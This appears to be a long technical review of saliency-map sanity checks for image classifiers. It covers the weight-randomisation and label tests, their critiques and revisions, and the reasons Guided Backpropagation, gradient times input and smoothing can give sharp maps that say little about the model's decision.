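- SSIM (structural similarity index): compare the maps patch by patch, using the average, the variance and the covariance of the values.
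- HOG (histograms of oriented gradients): record the directions of the edges in each small square of the two maps, and correlate the records.

Both rank correlations are Spearman correlations. For $n$ pixels without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

To calibrate the four measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four were very close to zero, so a value well above zero means two maps have something in common.

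### Which methods passed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. Their maps hardly changed however many layers had random weights. In one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, scrambling every weight left the Guided Backpropagation maps practically indistinguishable from the originals. The method partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the weights are. In the label test, its maps changed somewhat but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

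Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. SmoothGrad also passed, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that its maps for a scrambled network look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

### Integrated Gradients and gradient times input

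Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, both maps still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had random weights. Absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all remained high, but signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

In both methods, random weights change the gradients but not the brightness values they are multiplied by. A simplified example is a row of five pixels, each with a gradient of either +1 or −1. Rank 5 is the highest value.

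| Pixel | Brightness | Map, trained weights | Rank | Map, random weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | −0.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 2 |

Scrambling has flipped the signs of pixels 2, 3 and 4. A heatmap of absolute values looks the same before and after, and the absolute rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, the squared rank differences sum to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/120 = 0$. Real gradients also vary in size, so the two heatmaps of a real photograph are similar but not identical. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that brightness dominates the heatmap by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. The products still looked like the images, especially for digits on a black background.

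Researchers had already argued about this result. An earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random networks produce maps visually and numerically similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* that the numerical similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

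One choice that raised the correlation was discarding the signs of the attributions. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the average correlation over 50 MNIST digits fell to 0.0. The other choice was including the black background. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference image always gives those pixels exactly zero. Two maps that share so many zeros have a high absolute rank correlation whatever the values of the other pixels. Even if only half the pixels are zero in both maps and the rest are random positive numbers, the correlation is above 0.8.

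With black pixels excluded, randomising the output layer lowered the absolute rank correlation to about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly found nearly the same value, 0.424, between two maps made by multiplying a digit by random numbers. The remaining similarity therefore came from the digit's brightness, with no visible contribution from the trained weights.

The numbers in an Integrated Gradients map depend on the weights, although most of what a person sees in an unsigned heatmap does not. Sundararajan and Taly recommended showing positive and negative values separately, and they agreed that visualisation needed more work, since people look at the picture and not the numbers. Separate colours help, but Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could still mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a genuine explanation, because the shape of the digit is so clear.

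### Dependence on the task and the network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method can fail the weight test because of the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network may already respond to the digit because something is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so the two maps would agree even if both were accurate. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem because they show one centred object that matches the label.

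In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it affects both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore proposed averaging over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,\big[M(x; f_t) - M(x; f_0)\big]$$

Here $M(x; f_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, $f_0$ is an untrained network, and $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the image comes from task $t$. The original test used only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

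They then designed tasks that require a trained network to use different parts of the image from those an untrained one would use. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50 percent of the digits, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both reached 99 percent accuracy. For the same picture, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps differed from the map for a random network.

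The last task paired small photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave each pair the label of the photograph from the first group. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a network with random weights and for one that had not learned the new task. Plain gradients also highlighted the correct photograph, so both methods passed.

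These experiments refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the model, but the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. On ordinary photographs, such as those used to debug a boat classifier, the method still gives nearly the same outline for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both of these pass careful versions of it.

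The design of the network matters too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the weight test to networks that find and name several objects in a picture. For each combination of saliency method and detector, they examined 15 detections and scored the randomised detector's maps by eye on six properties, such as whether a map resembled the output of an edge detector. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights.

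| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation on it is the same as plain gradients. For Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised their SSIM similarity to the originals because the patterns matched. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depended more on the detector than on the attribution method. This finding is tentative because it rests on only three detectors and subjective scores, but the ReLU example shows that a method's failure on one network may not carry over to another.

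### Problems with scrambling from the top down

The weight test and pixel removal can rank methods in opposite orders. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the removal test, which replaced the 30 highest-rated patches with blurred copies. They did worse in the weight test. Removal tests have their own biases, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which test is wrong, but Binder and colleagues found two faults in the weight test.

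One fault is that noise improves the result. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and covariance $c$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Suppose that two methods both keep exactly the same pattern after scrambling, but one of them adds noise with three times the variance of the pattern, and the noise is different each time. If the pattern has variance 1, the covariance is 1 in both cases. Ignoring the constants, the factor on the right is $2/(1+1) = 1$ for the clean method and $2/(4+4) = 0.25$ for the noisy one. The noisy method looks far more sensitive to the weights, although neither pattern has changed. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage in this test. Binder and colleagues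 proved that, unless the covariance is negative, unrelated random maps get the best possible SSIM.

The other fault is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of still water, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the water dark before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and the strong ones are five times larger. According to a theorem of Binder and colleagues, when the strong signals contribute positively, the weak ones together have only about a 6 percent chance of contributing more. The theorem covers a single unit, but maps for a partly scrambled VGG-16 are consistent with it, since they still highlighted facial features and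 the outline of a fish.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) illustrates the same effect with a photograph of a sea lion. As the randomisation moved down through VGG-16, the animal's shape disappeared from the map before the edges did, because the layers that detect edges were still intact.

The effect is strongest in networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the network still behaved largely as before, a faithful map should barely have changed, so it would have scored poorly on the test.

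These arguments explain why a good map may stay partly the same, but they don't excuse every failure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps from before and after scrambling had a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. Those layers use the detected features to choose a class, so agreement this close suggests that the map contains almost no information about how the network chose.

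Several of Binder's co-authors helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which the weight test had ranked poorly, so they were not neutral. But their point about noise follows from the SSIM formula. They accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes, and recommend using the test to detect any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. They first randomised the layers from the bottom up instead of the top down, so that the learned features disappear at the start. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to chance as soon as one layer was random, in either order. But all the maps changed more under the bottom-up order, including those from Guided Backpropagation, which had hardly changed under the top-down order. The gaps between methods also became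 smaller, although the ranking stayed roughly the same.

The Smooth test reduces the advantage of noisy maps. For both the trained and the scrambled network, it adds random noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting maps, then compares the two averages. Gradient maps then looked much less sensitive to the weights, while the result for Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Binder and colleagues predicted the direction of this change, but most of the gap remains. Averaging also makes gradient maps resemble SmoothGrad maps, so the test no longer evaluates quite the same maps that a user would see.

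Their Efficient test drops the comparison between maps altogether. It scrambles the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$\mathrm{eMPRT} = \frac{H(\hat M) - H(M)}{H(M)}, \qquad H(M) = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b$$

$M$ is the original map, $\hat M$ is the map after scrambling, and $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose values fall in bin $b$ of a 100-bin histogram. A higher score is better. For example, a map with 90 percent of its pixels in one bin and 10 percent in another has an entropy $H$ of 0.325. If scrambling changes the split to half and half, the entropy rises to 0.693 and the score is 1.13.

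This score ranked Guided Backpropagation above gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. It's hard to know how much weight to give this ranking, because a gradient map is already disordered before scrambling, so its entropy may not be able to rise much. The histogram also ignores where the values are. If a bright spot moved from the bird to an empty corner, the score would be 0 even though the map would highlight a different part of the image.

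As a control, Hedström and colleagues included maps of random numbers, which should score lowest. These maps scored lower on the Efficient test than on the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly lower than the random maps.

They also rated each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances to the image or the network and changed under large ones. Average reliability across their 16 combinations of data, network and attribution methods was 0.65 for the Efficient test, 0.62 for the Smooth test and 0.61 for the original, so the revisions were small improvements. The maps from every attribution method they tested changed to some degree when they randomised the weights, so all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, passed if any change counts as a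 pass.

### What passing establishes

A pass shows that the weights affect the map, but not that the map describes their effect correctly. If a faithful method reversed the sign of every value, its maps would be wrong, but those from the trained and scrambled networks would be exactly as similar as before. Maps made of random numbers, generated anew each time, also pass without any access to the network. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the two tests as necessary but not sufficient, while *Unifying VXAI* lists the weight test among measures of fidelity.

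Distinguishing a working network from a broken one is also an easy test. In practice, people want to compare networks that both work, such as a classifier that recognises boats by their hulls and one that relies on the water. A method could pass the weight test and still highlight the boat in the same way for both. Yona and Greenfeld's two networks, one trained to name the digit and the other to name the added shape, are a better model of this problem.

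A failure can be more informative if scrambling changed the network's predictions and the similarity measure is suitable. A map that stays the same is then no use for debugging the model on images of that kind.

### Tests on vision transformers

Researchers still run the weight test on new methods, and results on vision transformers can depend heavily on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a small transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution maps. The test used four images from each of seven datasets. After every weight was scrambled, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests that the method fails the test. However, their rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the pixels overlapped by 10.9 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance.

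Cosine similarity is misleading here because the maps are smooth and contain no negative values. If two pixels change from 10 and 11 to 11 and 10, their order reverses, but the cosine similarity is still 0.995. After scrambling, Integrated Gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.628, while a method that combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights had one near 1. That method had the best deletion and insertion scores in the comparison, but the paper treats them with caution because of the high cosine similarity. However, the method's ranking of the pixels had also changed, so the high similarity is weak evidence against it.

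Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, randomised their transformer's weights from the top layer down. Rank and Pearson correlations between the new maps and the originals fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test cannot show that. The network's design is better evidence, because the class score is an exact sum of contributions from the patches, and the map displays those contributions.

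*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares pretrained transformers of different sizes by scrambling ten randomly chosen layers. Its score is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the maps from before and after scrambling, so a map that became its own negative would count as unchanged. The paper also shuffles the image's pixels and checks that the map changes, but an edge detector would pass that test. Both results come from a single batch of 32 pet photographs.

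## How a map can look sharp without describing the decision

Guided Backpropagation can produce a map showing a recognisable cat even when the network's weights are random, so the clarity of its maps can't come from what the network has learned. Maps also look clearer when a method multiplies them by the image, averages them over noisy copies of the image or enlarges them from a coarse grid, and when the network is trained differently. Only some of these changes add information about the model.

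### Three backward rules at a ReLU

As Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, the gradient and deconvolution differ only at the ReLU units, and the same is true of Guided Backpropagation. Let $y$ be the number that enters a ReLU on the way forward and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the way back. The signal $T$ that each rule passes down is

$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{deconvolution}} = \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$$

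where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For four example units, the rules give:

| Unit | $y$ | $R$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient column contains true derivatives. Unit 3 was active and counted against the class, but the other two rules discard it.

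*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the deconvolution rule to reconstruct the input pattern that had activated a unit. Features are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction shouldn't be negative, and the rule therefore drops negative signals. This makes sense for reconstructing an input, but not for explaining a classification, where evidence against the class also matters.

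### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that Guided Backpropagation mostly redraws its input. Their proof concerns a small network with random weights. One layer applies $N$ filters to every small patch of the image, a ReLU follows, and a final layer combines the results into class scores. For a single patch $p$, with filters $w_i$ and class weights $v_i$, the argument runs as follows:

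1. About half of the filters respond to the patch, namely those with $w_i^\top p > 0$. They differ in many ways, but all of them partly resemble the patch.
2. The map for the patch is a sum of these filters, each multiplied by its class weight.
3. In a gradient map, the class weights are negative as often as positive. The resemblance to the patch therefore cancels out, leaving noise.
4. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative class weights. Now the resemblance adds up, and the differences between the filters cancel out.
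5. The redrawn patches overlap and together form the image.

If all weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, then as $N$ grows,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,v_i)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i^\top p>0]\;w_i \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

The right-hand side contains the patch but not the class, so every class gets the same picture.

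A patch of two pixels with values $(1, 0)$, for example, shows the effect. Four filters respond to it: $(0.92, 0.38)$, $(0.92, -0.38)$, $(0.38, 0.92)$ and $(0.38, -0.92)$. Class A weights them 1, −1, −1 and 1, and class B uses the opposite weights.

| | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (0, −1.08) | (1.30, −0.54) |
| Class B | (0, 1.08) | (1.30, 0.54) |

The two gradient maps are exact opposites, as they should be for classes with opposite weights. Both Guided Backpropagation maps are brightest at the first pixel, because that pixel is bright in the image. With hundreds of filters, the remaining difference between these two maps would average out.

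Deconvolution includes filters whether or not they responded, so it averages filters that point in every direction and produces noise. Max-pooling layers in the network change this because they keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which mostly selects units that responded.

The proof requires many filters relative to the patch size. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. A unit connected to the whole photograph would need far more, which is why the local connections of a convolutional network matter. Recovering the image exactly also requires all patches to have the same overall brightness, $\lVert p\rVert$. Otherwise dark patches come out too bright compared with the rest. For deeper networks, the argument relies on an approximation that holds when the layers are wide.

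The Gaussian assumption is stronger than necessary. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved a similar result for any random weights that favour no direction. They tested it on VGG-16 by measuring the cosine similarity between map and image. The maps recovered the image about equally well with Gaussian weights and with non-Gaussian weights that favour no direction, but did clearly worse with weights that favour some directions.

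Trained weights satisfy neither version of the assumption, and Nie and colleagues' explanation for them is looser. Trained filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so the map leaves out patches without those patterns and recovers only part of the image. To explain why the class still makes little difference to the map, the researchers compared two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that their weights had very similar histograms. This is weak evidence compared with their experiments on trained networks, because two units can have similar histograms even when their weights are attached to different features.

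### Experiments on image recovery

Nie and colleagues first tested random networks on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and deconvolution produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the photograph shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the fully connected network recovered the cat less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Adding max-pooling to the convolutional network made the deconvolution map recognisable, as the theory predicts.

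They then took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and made maps for two randomly chosen classes per photograph. In a trained VGG-16, the average distance between the two maps was much larger for gradients than for Guided Backpropagation or deconvolution. In another test, they changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two stayed almost the same.

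A map that barely changes with the class can't explain why the network chose that class, so these results are strong evidence against Guided Backpropagation. They are weaker evidence for gradients, because two maps of unrelated noise would also differ greatly, and gradients fluctuate between nearly identical images even when the prediction stays the same.

Training does affect Guided Backpropagation maps. When Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights layer by layer from the bottom, each block of convolutional layers removed more of the background. Loading the fully connected layers, which make the final choice, changed almost nothing. The maps therefore contain some information about which patterns pass the convolutional filters, but very little about how the network chooses between classes. Randomising the first convolutional layer alone made the map blurry. In the original randomisation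 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the maps had stayed identical when early layers changed, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced that result to a bug in the test code.

Zheng and colleagues interpret such maps more favourably. They agree that the maps are not importance scores, but argue that they show which input information the network uses. To test this, they fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 as if they were images. The network's original predictions were more often correct when the map alone produced similar evidence for the predicted class. This suggests a use for the maps, but the experiment lacks an important control. A network might also recognise an object in an edge detector's output, so running the same test on edge maps would show how much the method itself contributes.

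### Other methods that lose the class

A popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation passes back only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues showed that this version loses information about the class because each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to push every signal in the same direction.

Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two-thirds of its signal to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. One class starts with the signal $(1, 0)$ and another with $(0, 1)$. After one layer the signals are $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$. After four layers they are $(0.506, 0.494)$ and $(0.494, 0.506)$, and the resulting maps would look the same.

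Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps was very close to 1 for methods that lose information about the class, including Guided Backpropagation, deconvolution and positive-only relevance propagation. For the other methods, it was 0.4 to 0.8. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, kept the class information because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

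Few people noticed this partly because most photographs in the standard datasets show one kind of object, so a map for the wrong class still highlights that object. Sixt and colleagues also note that these methods tend to highlight outlines, although convolutional networks often rely more on texture. For instance, such a network can misclassify a cat-shaped figure covered in elephant skin, and a neat outline of the cat would explain that mistake poorly.

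### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input can show edges that come only from the photograph, as Smilkov and colleagues pointed out, and it can also hide the decisive evidence.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes the digit 3 from the digit 8, written in white on black. An 8 has ink on its left side where a 3 has gaps. Take two pixels from the gaps, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two from the strokes, $x_3$ and $x_4$, and let the score for "3" be

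$$S = -2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 + x_4$$

For a 3, the gap pixels are 0 and the stroke pixels are 1, so the score is 2. Filling the gaps would lower it to −2. Now store the same image with inverted values, so that black is 1 and white is 0, and adjust the formula so that the classifier makes exactly the same predictions:

| Pixels | Gradient, black = 0 | Gradient times input, black = 0 | Gradient, black = 1 | Gradient times input, black = 1 |
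|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, $x_1$ and $x_2$ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stroke, $x_3$ and $x_4$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The map shows a neat white 3 without the gaps when black is encoded as 0, but highlights only the gaps when black is encoded as 1, even though the image and the classifier's behaviour are the same. Integrated Gradients produces the first map with a black reference image and the second with a white one.

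Multiplying the gradient by the input image adds no information about the model, because the viewer already has the image. It does turn the effect of a small change in a pixel into an estimate of that pixel's contribution compared with a value of zero. But a sharp digit in the resulting map can mislead viewers into thinking the method has found the decisive pixels.

The same problem affects methods whose names don't indicate any multiplication. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a proof that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation and one version of DeepLIFT are equivalent to gradient times input. The proof applies to ReLU networks without constant terms and with an all-zero reference image.

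### Averaging and enlarging

SmoothGrad removes noise by a more informative process, because it computes a new gradient for every noisy copy of the image. The average gradient is the gradient of a smoothed version of the class score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[S_c(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

Smoothing can help when the score has tiny ripples. For example, a model with one pixel might have the score $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the gradient is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to $x$ and averaging the gradients gives almost exactly 1, which better describes how the score changes over any visible distance. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020)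 uses a ripple of this kind to show that two models with almost equal outputs can have very different gradients.

The smoothed map therefore contains real information about the model, but about its behaviour on many nearby images. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, this makes local attributions slightly less precise. At the noise levels that Smilkov and colleagues recommended, the noisy copies also look different from the original, and a network may respond to them differently. The best amount of noise varied from image to image, and Smilkov and colleagues judged it by eye, which favours maps that look plausible.

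Enlarging a coarse map adds no information about the model. In a ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so a Grad-CAM map starts as 49 numbers. When the map is stretched over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each position covers 1,024 pixels. If two neighbouring positions have the values 0 and 1, interpolation fills the space between them with intermediate values that the network didn't compute. The resulting smooth edge doesn't show where the evidence ends, and a ship's thin mast would look as wide as its hull. Units this deep in the network also respond to large parts of the photograph, so a bright position doesn't necessarily mark exactly where the evidence came from.

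Smooth maps can also gain an unearned advantage when researchers remove pixels and retrain, as Song and colleagues showed with random rectangles.

### Robust models and plausible gradients

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even when they have been altered slightly to cause mistakes. Several groups have found that networks trained this way have more plausible gradient maps than ordinary networks. Training on noisy images has a similar effect, and Smilkov and colleagues got their cleanest maps by combining it with SmoothGrad. These comparisons change the model and keep the attribution method the same, so a clearer map doesn't show that the method has become more accurate.

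Srinivas and Fleuret also question what the gradient of a class score describes in the first place. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves a softmax classifier's predictions unchanged but adds $\nabla g(x)$ to the gradient of each score. If $g(x) = \sum_i a_i x_i$ and the numbers $a_i$ form a drawing of a cat, the cat will appear in every class's gradient map. Subtracting one class's gradient from another's removes the drawing, because $g$ is the same for both.

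Ordinary networks have no such drawing deliberately built in, so Srinivas and Fleuret looked for another reason why gradients resemble objects. They interpret $e^{S_c(x)}$ as an unscaled estimate of how likely the image $x$ is among images of class $c$. The gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. Fur, for example, makes a picture more typical of both cats and dogs, so it could appear in both maps even if it doesn't help the network tell them apart.

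To test this idea, they trained a ResNet-18 in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was ordinary training. The second added score matching, which encourages the gradients to describe the distribution of real images, and the third added anti-score-matching, which discourages this. The fourth penalised large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

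| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Score matching and the penalty also gave cleaner gradient maps than ordinary training, and anti-score-matching gave the noisiest. So gradients can become clearer while the classifier becomes less accurate. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that adversarial training works in a similar way, but left that for later work.

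In another experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to find the pixels least relevant to the ordinary network, replaced those pixels with the average colour and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. It stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using maps from the score-matched and penalised networks than when they were chosen using its own maps. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the other two networks' maps explain the ordinary network better than its own maps do.

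This conclusion is hard to accept, because those maps were made without using the ordinary network. If only that network had learned to rely on a watermark, the maps could not show it. More likely, all four networks learned similar features from the same photographs, and cleaner gradients locate those features more reliably. A map made from another network can then pass a removal test by locating the shared features, while missing anything specific to the network being tested.

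Nielsen and colleagues asked directly whether robust networks have more faithful maps. Their test, EvalAttAI, avoids deleting pixels. It repeatedly adds a faint copy of the map $M$ to the image,

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,M$$

and measures how quickly accuracy falls. A faster fall counts as greater faithfulness. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which keeps track of the uncertainty in its weights. On CIFAR-10 these had validation accuracies of 84, 70 and 68 percent.

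Across CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets, no network produced consistently more faithful maps for all six attribution methods. The Bayesian network did best with plain gradients. Only gradients and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise, although Guided Backpropagation often gives much clearer pictures.

The test is biased toward gradients, since a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change has the most effect. It may also disadvantage robust networks, because their training makes them resist small changes. Nielsen and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each result with random noise, but a network trained on noise may be unusually resistant to it. None of their networks had adversarial training, so the experiment does not show whether such training makes maps more faithful.

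A clean gradient map may still be correct for a robust network, since the network might ignore the background. That could be a good reason to use a robust network, but training one doesn't help someone who wants to know why an existing network made a mistake, because it replaces the model they need to explain.

### When a noisy map is right

A faithful gradient map may contain scattered specks. If a linear classifier relies on twenty pixels scattered across the image, its gradient map correctly shows twenty specks. SmoothGrad would not change this map, because a linear model has the same gradient at every input. Blurring the map would make it look better, but it would also spread the attribution to pixels that the model ignores.

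Kim, Seo and colleagues argued in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) that many of the specks in a deep network's saliency map come from features that are irrelevant to the decision but still pass through the network's ReLUs. They covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. The patch contained no information about the class, but the gradient there was still nonzero.

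Kim and colleagues also marked the objects in 100 images and switched off parts of the network's intermediate layers. Switching off object features reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than switching off background features did. Yet, judging by eye, the background features had passed through the layers about as readily as the object features. They observed that small background gradients in the upper layers grew through repeated multiplication on the way down to the pixels.

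The patch experiment shows that gradients can highlight pixels that are useless for the task, but it doesn't show that the gradients are wrong. Kim and colleagues measured the attribution on the patch after using the same patch in every image, so the network had not been trained to ignore changes in those pixels. Its output may have been sensitive to them, in which case the gradient would have measured that sensitivity correctly. It would be a mistake, though, to read the sensitivity as a reason for the prediction. Kim and colleagues also caution that some of the noise in a gradient map may not come from irrelevant features.

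Their remedy, RectGrad, passes a signal back through a unit only if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that only the top 2 percent of units in each layer pass a signal back. Finally, RectGrad multiplies the result by the image and removes negative values. With a threshold of zero, this gives the same map as multiplying the Guided Backpropagation result by the image and then removing negative values.

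Kim and colleagues tested RectGrad on CIFAR-10 by retraining networks after either removing the highest-rated pixels or keeping only those pixels. Lower is better in both columns:

| Map | Removing the top pixels | Keeping the top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
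| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The gradient maps did no better than random ones. RectGrad did best in both tests, but its lead was large only in the test that keeps pixels. This supports the idea that RectGrad discards irrelevant pixels, but because the tests retrain the network, the result is only indirect evidence about the original network.

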